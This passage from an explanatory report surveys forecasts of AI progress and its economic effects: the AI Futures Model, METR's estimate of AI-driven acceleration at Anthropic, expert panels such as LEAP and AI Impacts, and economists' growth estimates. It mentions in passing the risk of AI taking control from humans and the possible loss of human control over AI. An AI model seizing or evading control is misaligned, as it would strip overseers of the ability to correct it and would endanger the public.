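Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That left a 20% chance that human coders would still be needed in 2035, even if development went as fast as technically possible. Lifland's December 2025 forecast had an even longer tail, reaching 90% only in 2085.

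### The November 2026 update

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published an investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress from AI. Making employees work 1.7 times as fast would speed up progress much less, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

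In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%, even though it forecast the fastest progress of the three versions. He also gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. He and his co-authors now all consider it likely in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they are campaigning for one, beginning with an industry-wide pause, so their unconditional probabilities must be lower.

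They reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of AI's help keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| The uplift gained per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
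| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if AI can improve explosively through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives a later date if the runs must also have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because this condition excludes many of the fastest runs.

These methods agree on 2027 or soon afterwards, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company. Some use its employees' estimates or its ratings of its own work, and others depend on the recent speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration factor were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with AI still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would be only about 1.2, the value assumed for six months earlier. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the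 most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

February 2027 is also the least trustworthy date in the table. Lifland and colleagues obtained it by discarding nearly all the runs of a model that had just failed a test. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The surviving runs are a good guide if only the guessed inputs were wrong, but may not be if the equations were wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

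Others who take the evidence seriously forecast a later date than the group does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the sudden change in people's forecasts is a correction, because they had not believed what the AI companies were reporting about their own progress.

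Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed less than he expected. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

### Paul Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what its developers intend, and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Speaking for himself in an interview published on 16 November, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is broadly in line with the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI before 2028, since superintelligence is harder to reach than TED-AI.

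According to the excerpts in thezvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he changed his mind because of how well AI now performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's recent finding at Anthropic. Since he relied on METR's finding, his forecast is not independent support for the AI Futures Project's.

Christiano had presented more of the evidence the week before in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems had done less than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by the time of the lecture. Over two months, he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, but he stressed that he had little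 confidence in the data.

Christiano drew an analogy with mathematics. He claimed that AI had brought more progress in that field in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. But it also receives far more money and attention. Computing power matters here because a mathematician can often check a proof without running anything, whereas a new training method needs an experiment. The analogy is therefore strongest if research taste can make up for scarce chips, which a fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model also requires.

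Christiano offered no numerical model. In the lectures, he calls any figure for the risk that AI takes control from humans a subjective opinion, though he considers that risk high within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). His expected dates have changed greatly. The summary of Patel's earlier interview, also titled *Paul Christiano*, gives his forecast then as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. It doesn't specify the milestone, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable with his new forecast.

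Even people who worry about AI taking over rarely forecast disaster within months. Mother Jones reports that most of them expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

### Guessed inputs and curved trends

Much of the AI Futures Model is guesswork. The AI Futures Project itself describes the inputs that don't come from data as "intuitive guesses". Its defence is that people who forecast without a model also guess, but in their heads, where nobody can inspect or change the guesses. Anyone can enter different values for the model's inputs on the project's website. The project also believes that extending measured trends has worked better in the past than intuition alone. These are good reasons to build an explicit model, but building one doesn't make the poorly known inputs any more accurate.

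In December 2025, Lifland set his median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. If METR's November estimate is roughly right, the model's date was already too late, and his adjustment made the forecast less accurate.

Trends that grow faster than exponentially raise a different problem, because a slight curve in recent data can make the forecast date of a distant milestone much earlier. The theoretical argument for such a curve in time horizons is that if AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some date, which never happens on an exponential trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that a purely exponential trend would delay his Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, it would arrive in 2030 even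 without a curve.

At that time he didn't think the faster progress since 2024 was the beginning of the curve. Scores had also sped up on other benchmarks, where there was no theoretical reason to expect a curve. He attributed the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Companies had expanded it rapidly and couldn't keep doing so at the same rate, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By November 2026, he and his colleagues believed that progress had accelerated instead.

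Using coding uplift makes the forecast less sensitive to the shape of the trend, but growth in uplift could also slow. Halstead suggested that this might happen if AI's skill improves faster than its trustworthiness, since engineers save less time when they can't rely on the work.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and so greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. It cites data from inside OpenAI, where the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. This argument most weakens forecast dates that depend on time horizons. An uplift forecast avoids it only if the uplift figures describe real work accurately, and the forecasters themselves suspect that Anthropic's employees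 overestimate how much AI helps them.

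## The view of expert panels and others who expect slower progress

The typical expert in the large surveys expects AI to outperform people at cognitive work in the 2040s or around 2050, well after Lifland and Edelman do. Hundreds or thousands of people answer the same questions in these surveys, so no single person's guesses decide the result. But most respondents give each question far less thought than a forecaster who builds a model to answer it.

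### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would consult. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and "superforecasters", so called for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, also answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

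On many questions, each expert gives a low, a central and a high estimate. The expert thinks there is a 25% chance that the true figure is below the low estimate and a 25% chance that it is above the high one. The institute reports the median of the central estimates as the view of "the median expert".

That single number does not show how much of the spread comes from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues measure both by pooling the experts' full distributions. Suppose one expert thinks outcomes of 10% and 20% are equally likely, and another thinks the same of 20% and 30%. Their central estimates are 15% and 25%, and the joint average is 20%. Each expert's outcomes lie five points from that expert's central estimate, and each central estimate lies five points from the joint average, so uncertainty and disagreement each account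 for half the variance. The split in the real panel is almost the same, with 49% of the variation within individual experts' forecasts and 51% between them. Even if everyone agreed on whose central estimates to trust, about half the spread would remain.

### What LEAP expects by 2030 and 2040

These are the median expert's forecasts from the panel's first three surveys:

| Question | Earlier level | 2030 | 2040 |
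|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | – |
| US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | – | – | 60% chance |

The experts' forecast that 18% of work hours will be AI-assisted may be too low, because they saw a starting level of 2% that economists later revised to 4.1%. Their forecast was a ninefold increase from the original level, but it is only a little more than a fourfold increase from the revised one. The forecast also implies little about how many jobs AI will take over, since a person still works the assisted hours.

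People had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or helping to solve another by 2040, and a quarter gave it less than 30%. OpenAI has since claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems, so this forecast may be resolved long before 2040. The experts disagreed even more about medicine. The most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

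In the LEAP survey, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" progress as the description of AI in 2030, and 28% to choose "slow" progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported this widely repeated result as the average expert's probabilities of rapid and slow progress, but the institute has since reworded it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the difference. An expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

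### Artificial general intelligence around 2050

LEAP first asked for a date for AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, compared with human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

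The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Without the condition, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. Multiplying the medians gives a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065. These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median date.

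The definition accounts for some of the gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's. Under it, AGI doesn't count as having arrived if AI falls short in even one occupation, or if a company keeps the system for its own use. But if TED-AI arrived before 2030, as Kokotajlo expects, companies would probably be selling a system that met the definition well before 2050, so most of the gap must come from different expectations about AI.

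Some of these expectations are less cautious. The median expert thinks that by 2030 AI will complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success. The median superforecaster expects this by 2028. The panel also rates AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. On average, experts give a 35% chance to level 9 or above, although the answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. Many of them evidently think AI could change society enormously without meeting the definition of AGI.

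The panel's views have changed only slightly. Among people who answered the same question about society in mid-2025 and again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In roughly the second half of that period, Lifland moved up his forecast date for the Automated Coder by two years. LEAP's ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, so the panel's AGI dates are still those from spring. They predate METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

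### The AI Impacts survey and the effect of wording

The other large source is a survey of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. The research group AI Impacts has run the survey four times since 2016. It asks some respondents when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

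| Survey year | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents. Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 people for the third, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It invited 19,874 people, of whom about 10% replied, and analysed 1,580 responses. The newest HLMI date is therefore based on answers given before *AI 2027* appeared, which don't reflect how these researchers reacted to the events of 2025 and 2026.

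The gap between the columns is hard to justify. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet the 2024 respondents put it 56 years later. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including the time firms need to adopt the technology, but the definition covers only when such machines could be built.

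AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap. In comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*, its researchers call the difference an apparent framing effect, to the extent that the two questions describe the same event. Mowshowitz suggests that respondents may have expected people to keep at least one job closed to machines. Someone who pictures judges or priests might well give a later date than someone who pictures a list of tasks.

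The form of the answer matters too. Some respondents name the year by which an event has a given probability, and others give the probability that it happens by a given year. Each person supplies three such pairs. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve through each person's three points and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The 2016 analysis averaged the probabilities, so respondents with very late dates pulled the result later. LEAP uses the median expert forecast, which is less sensitive to them.

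The forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same thing are 56 years apart, so the dates in either column are weak evidence. Changes within a column are better evidence because the wording stayed the same. Even so, part of the drop between 2022 and 2023 may reflect a change in who was asked, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the survey expanded from two publication venues to six. That explanation is less likely for the five-year drop from 2023 to 2024, because the survey again drew on six venues.

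### How the date depends on who answers

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, gives much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. More than 1,800 people had made forecasts for each.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus's AGI definition as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which an AI doesn't need for remote work, but leaves out long independent projects and original scientific insight, so an AI might meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI. A group of 33 superforecasters used the same definition in 2022 and gave a median chance of only 25% for AGI by 2048, although they answered before ChatGPT appeared.

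Respondents to an open survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* were even more self-selected and gave an even earlier date. In the 2025 edition, their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Impacts sample is probably biased toward later dates. It likely includes too few employees of leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names.

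It isn't clear how much that omission matters. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. But Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the leading companies. Both findings could be right, because LEAP's early questions were mostly about AI's abilities and use, and people can agree on those while disagreeing about self-improvement.

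A newer but much smaller survey found disagreement even about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports answers that the news site Cybernews collected from 103 researchers in early October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, yet 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have believed both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it had already arrived or would within five years, so researchers who think current methods fall short don't always expect AGI to come late.

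### Learning on the job and long tasks

The median expert's forecasts put AGI about 20 years after AI that completes eight-hour software tasks. One possible reason is that AI learns poorly on the job. An employee who has spent a year at a company knows its customers, its unwritten rules and which mistakes to avoid. An AI system can keep notes, but notes may not be a good enough substitute for learning from experience.

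Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, lists this among the arguments for later dates. He adds that progress may become harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from, and that a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow research more than he expects. Even so, his median date for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, and he gives a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045. He gives even odds that another ten years or more will pass before AI actually does half of those jobs.

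Reliability on long tasks is another obstacle. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a wide range of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 AI will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks.

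Those rates are high for a single task but not for a long project. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the errors, a 97% success rate on each task gives a 74% chance of finishing without a failure, and an 88% rate gives only 28%. An AI that notices its own mistakes would do better. Mertens and colleagues also count work as successful if its quality is minimally sufficient, while LEAP's definition requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals. So even if the Mertens projection for 2030 is right, AGI could still arrive much later.

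Many experts also doubt that AI will speed up its own development enough to remove these obstacles quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Making six years of progress in two would mean tripling the pace, which is at the very top of the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic's recent acceleration.

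### Abilities and effects on the world

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, bases his case for slower change on what has already happened. The AI Futures Project paid him to criticise *AI 2040*, its optimistic scenario in which humanity hands control to AI in 2040. He thinks people shown today's benchmark scores 10 or 20 years ago would have expected AI to have gained great political power, made far-reaching scientific discoveries or at least eliminated much office work. Apart from AI companies' revenue, he finds the actual effects underwhelming. Anyone who forecasts a sudden leap should therefore explain why AI's abilities won't keep advancing faster than its effects over the next decade.

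Ngo offers several possible explanations. AI may rely more on memorisation than people do, so good results on familiar problems make it look more adaptable than it is. Slow steps in deploying AI may also limit its effects. He favours the explanation that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee cumulative progress. He argues that psychology has attracted many brilliant people, yet their work over recent decades hasn't produced a robust understanding of the mind. A large number of capable AI researchers might similarly produce many results without building on one another's work.

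Kokotajlo rejects the charge that his group accepts a sudden leap uncritically. He points to the forecasts he has published since 2021, which he considers fairly accurate. He overestimated AI's use in persuasion but underestimated AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to GDP. He also argues that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important kind. METR's estimate for Anthropic supports this argument if it is right. It would also mean that this effect could grow large inside a few companies before outsiders saw much change.

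Another reply to Ngo is that he picked the wrong measure. If people had been told that AI in mid-2026 could complete three-hour software tasks with 80% success, they might have predicted roughly the $100 billion in coding revenue that AI companies now earn. High exam scores misled them because short, self-contained problems turned out to need less general ability than they had thought. This reply is weakened by its use of hindsight to choose the measure. The systems that pass those exams are also far more general than anything people called narrow ten years ago, and they still haven't transformed the economy. Forecasters who now rely on time horizons or coding uplift could be misjudging what those measures imply in the same way.

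Ngo's own forecast is slow only by comparison. He thinks a sudden leap is possible, and he expects that in 10 to 20 years control over AI will matter about as much to world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does today.

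## The case for modest economic growth

Many economists expect the US economy to grow by only 3 to 4% a year even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Karger and colleagues found this by asking separately how far AI would advance and how fast the economy would grow at each level of progress. Most growth forecasts combine the two questions, so a low number could mean that the forecaster doubts either the technology or its economic effects.

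### Three scenarios for 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. Most of the economists study AI, growth or technological change, and just two came from a separate list of Nobel laureates and other well-known figures.

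The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. With slow progress, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. With moderate progress, it handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. With rapid progress, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

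On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The other groups' average forecasts for rapid progress ranged from 13% to 18%. For software, the slow scenario already looks too pessimistic. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano cited a test in which AI did about 40% of ten-hour freelance jobs acceptably, which is close to the standard the slow scenario sets for 2030.

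These are the economists' median forecasts, first based on their own expectations about AI and then assuming rapid progress. The growth rates are averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

| Measure | Recent level | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
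| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than the economists otherwise expect, but it would raise the median household's income by only about 7%, to $100,000, because more of the gains would go to owners of capital. The richest tenth of households last owned 80% of US wealth in 1939.

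Labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, would fall to 55% with rapid progress but only to 59.2% with slow progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. It equals about 11 million of today's adults, which they round to 10 million. The economists expect an unemployment rate of only 6%, but that rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

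The other groups expect somewhat faster growth if AI progress is rapid. For the late 2040s, the median forecast is 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public, and 5.3% among AI company employees and policy researchers combined. A quarter of that combined group forecast 10% or more.

### A disagreement about economics as well as AI

Sevilla and Edelman don't expect AI and robots as capable as those in the rapid scenario until after 2035. Yet they forecast growth of 10% by 2035, about three times what the economists expect in that scenario, where better AI arrives sooner. The survey didn't ask about the 2030s, so the economists may expect a short boom then that their answers don't show. If they don't, the gap must come largely from different views about how capable AI affects an economy.

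Karger and colleagues also measured how much the economists disagree. About 84% of the variation in forecasts of growth to 2030 is each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16% comes from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The researchers present this as evidence against the view that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about AI progress.

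The 0.3% is less surprising given that economists think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so its probability hardly affects their overall forecast. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The same change would raise it far more for someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 20%. The calculation therefore explains economists' disagreement with one another better than their disagreement with AI forecasters.

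Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one person could imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagined something far more capable. The most common departure from the scenario's description was to assume faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. An economist who assumed weak robots without saying so had a technological reason to forecast low growth.

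The LEAP panel's answers to a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 suggest that the result isn't peculiar to this sample. Economists on that panel considered rapid progress more likely, but their median growth forecasts under rapid progress were similar, at 3.0% for 2030 and 4.0% for 2050. Computer scientists' medians were 5.0% and 5.5%.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu's much lower estimate, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), rests on a short calculation using Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when an activity becomes slightly cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the activity's share of the economy's costs multiplied by the cost saving. For example, if bookkeeping accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 20% cheaper, productivity rises by 1%.

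Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs to the 2024 draft. AI could affect 20% of the tasks people do in the United States, and within ten years it would be profitable to automate 23% of those. AI therefore affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of all tasks. On each one it saves 27% of the labour cost. Labour is only part of a task's total cost, and the published result implies that it is about 57%, so the saving on the whole task is 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4%. The gain in productivity is

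0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154 = 0.0071,

which is 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the total to about 0.5%, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The next table changes his inputs. In its last row, the share of working time spent on remote-only tasks (30%) is used as those tasks' share of costs.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving per task | Gain over ten years | Extra growth per year (points) |
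|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| AI could affect half of all tasks | 11.5% | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0.2 |
| Automation is profitable for every task AI could affect | 20% | 15.4% | 3.1% | 0.3 |
| AI eliminates the labour cost of the affected tasks | 4.6% | 57% | 2.6% | 0.3 |
| AI affects 40% of tasks and halves their labour cost | 40% | 28.5% | 11.4% | 1.1 |
| AI does all remote-only tasks with no labour cost | 30% | 57% | 17.1% | 1.6 |

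Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs that could rise furthest matter most. Even if AI eliminated all labour costs, the saving per task would be less than four times his figure, whereas the share of tasks affected could rise more than twentyfold. His low result therefore depends mainly on his estimate that 4.6% of tasks are affected. That estimate looks dated, because the 20% figure behind it comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do when GPT-4 was the leading system.

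Economists who accept the formula can still reach a much higher number. Cunningham reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied it using their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's annual rate. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a comment on Acemoglu's draft from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also considers 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, but notes that Acemoglu's 0.71% is the total for a decade.

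### Forecasts from banks, budget offices and international bodies

Most institutions' estimates of AI's effect on growth fall between Acemoglu's estimate and the survey's rapid scenario. The table lists estimates that Cunningham collected, all from before 2026.

| Institution | Published | Period | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Ten years after widespread adoption | About 1.5 points a year on US labour productivity growth |
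| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | April 2025 | Five years | About 1% in total on productivity in Europe |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | June 2025 | Ten years | 0.4–1.3 points a year on labour productivity growth in countries such as the US and UK |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university group | September 2025 | To 2035 | 1.5% in total on US productivity and GDP |

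These estimates are not fully independent, because the IMF and the Penn Wharton model both use Acemoglu's assumption that automation will be profitable for 23% of the tasks that AI could affect. The Penn Wharton model assumes that AI could affect about 40% of the economy, twice Acemoglu's share, and its result is about twice as large as his. Goldman Sachs assumes that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, but it leaves out robots and gives no calendar date for widespread adoption.

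Government budget offices forecast total growth, not AI's contribution to it. Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine official and private forecasts for 2025–2029. Eight, including those of the Congressional Budget Office, the IMF, the OECD and Goldman Sachs, are between 1.9% and 2.1% a year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget forecast 2.8%. For the late 2040s, the two available forecasts are 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' forecast of 2.5% is about a percentage point higher, so they are less pessimistic about AI than a comparison with today's growth rate suggests.

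### Why growth might stay slow

Economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting capable AI to have modest effects. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. One respondent said adoption can even make productivity look worse at first, because companies spend money on retraining and new ways of working, which the statistics record as extra inputs with no extra output.

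Slow adoption explains a low growth forecast for 2030 better than one for 2050. According to Cunningham's summaries, Aghion and Bunel put the delay for electricity at about 30 years, and Goldman Sachs finds that productivity booms usually begin about 20 years after a breakthrough. If AI reached the rapid scenario in 2030, companies would have had 20 years to adopt it by 2050, and a boom should be starting by Goldman Sachs's estimate.

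Regulation could delay adoption further or keep AI out of some work. The IMF calculated that Europe would lose more than 30% of its productivity gain if rules on occupations, safety and data privacy halved AI's reach in the work they cover. That is a large loss, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between 3% and 10% growth.

Demand may also shift towards work that AI can't do. As AI makes some services cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them and more on things like personal care. The slowest-improving industries then make up more of the economy and hold back its growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and the OECD lowers its estimate to account for it. The economists in the survey expect a shift of this kind. With rapid AI progress, they forecast that care and service jobs will rise from 46% to 57% of the labour force by 2050, while industrial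 and skilled trade jobs will fall from 13% to 8%. However, the rapid scenario includes robots that work well in people's homes, which would weaken this argument.

Some respondents expected shortages of chips, energy and data centres, or thought an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars would offset part of the gain from AI. A few thought rapid progress could reduce growth by causing war, social unrest or the loss of human control over AI. These possibilities help explain why the economists' 80% interval for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7% if progress is rapid.

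Many of these forecasts are based on the steady growth of rich countries. The United States adopted computers and the internet without a lasting rise in its growth rate. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth and then faded, and GDP growth has not averaged more than 3.5% over any ten-year period since 1992–2001. GDP growth averaged 4.1% from 1951 to 1973, during the exceptional boom after the Second World War. Karger and colleagues report that several economists doubted whether a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

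On this view, the long-run growth trend already includes the effects of past inventions. An economy may need a steady supply of important new technologies just to keep growing at that rate, and AI could be the next one. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat every impressive technology as a break with history. The argument is weaker if AI can do nearly everything that workers do, because earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. No past technology resembles the one in the rapid scenario, so the historical record can't show what its effects would be. The survey may also have encouraged respondents to rely on the past by prominently displaying historical data on its forecasting screen.

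### What the cost-share calculation leaves out

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes because it relies on today's cost shares. In the table's last row, AI makes 30% of tasks 57% cheaper, and the theorem gives a productivity gain of 17%. But companies would do more of the cheaper tasks. If they kept spending the same share of their budgets on those tasks, productivity would rise by a factor of (1/0.43)^0.3, or about 29%. If they had to keep doing all tasks in the same proportions, the gain would be about 21%.

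A 29% gain over ten years adds about 2.6 points to annual growth, raising it from 2% to 4.6% before any extra investment. Sevilla's rule of thumb gives 5% if AI takes over the same tasks in the same time. The economist's formula and the AI forecaster's rule therefore give similar answers when they start from the same amount of automation. The difference between Acemoglu's 0.07 points and Sevilla's three points comes mostly from how many tasks each expects AI to take over within a decade.

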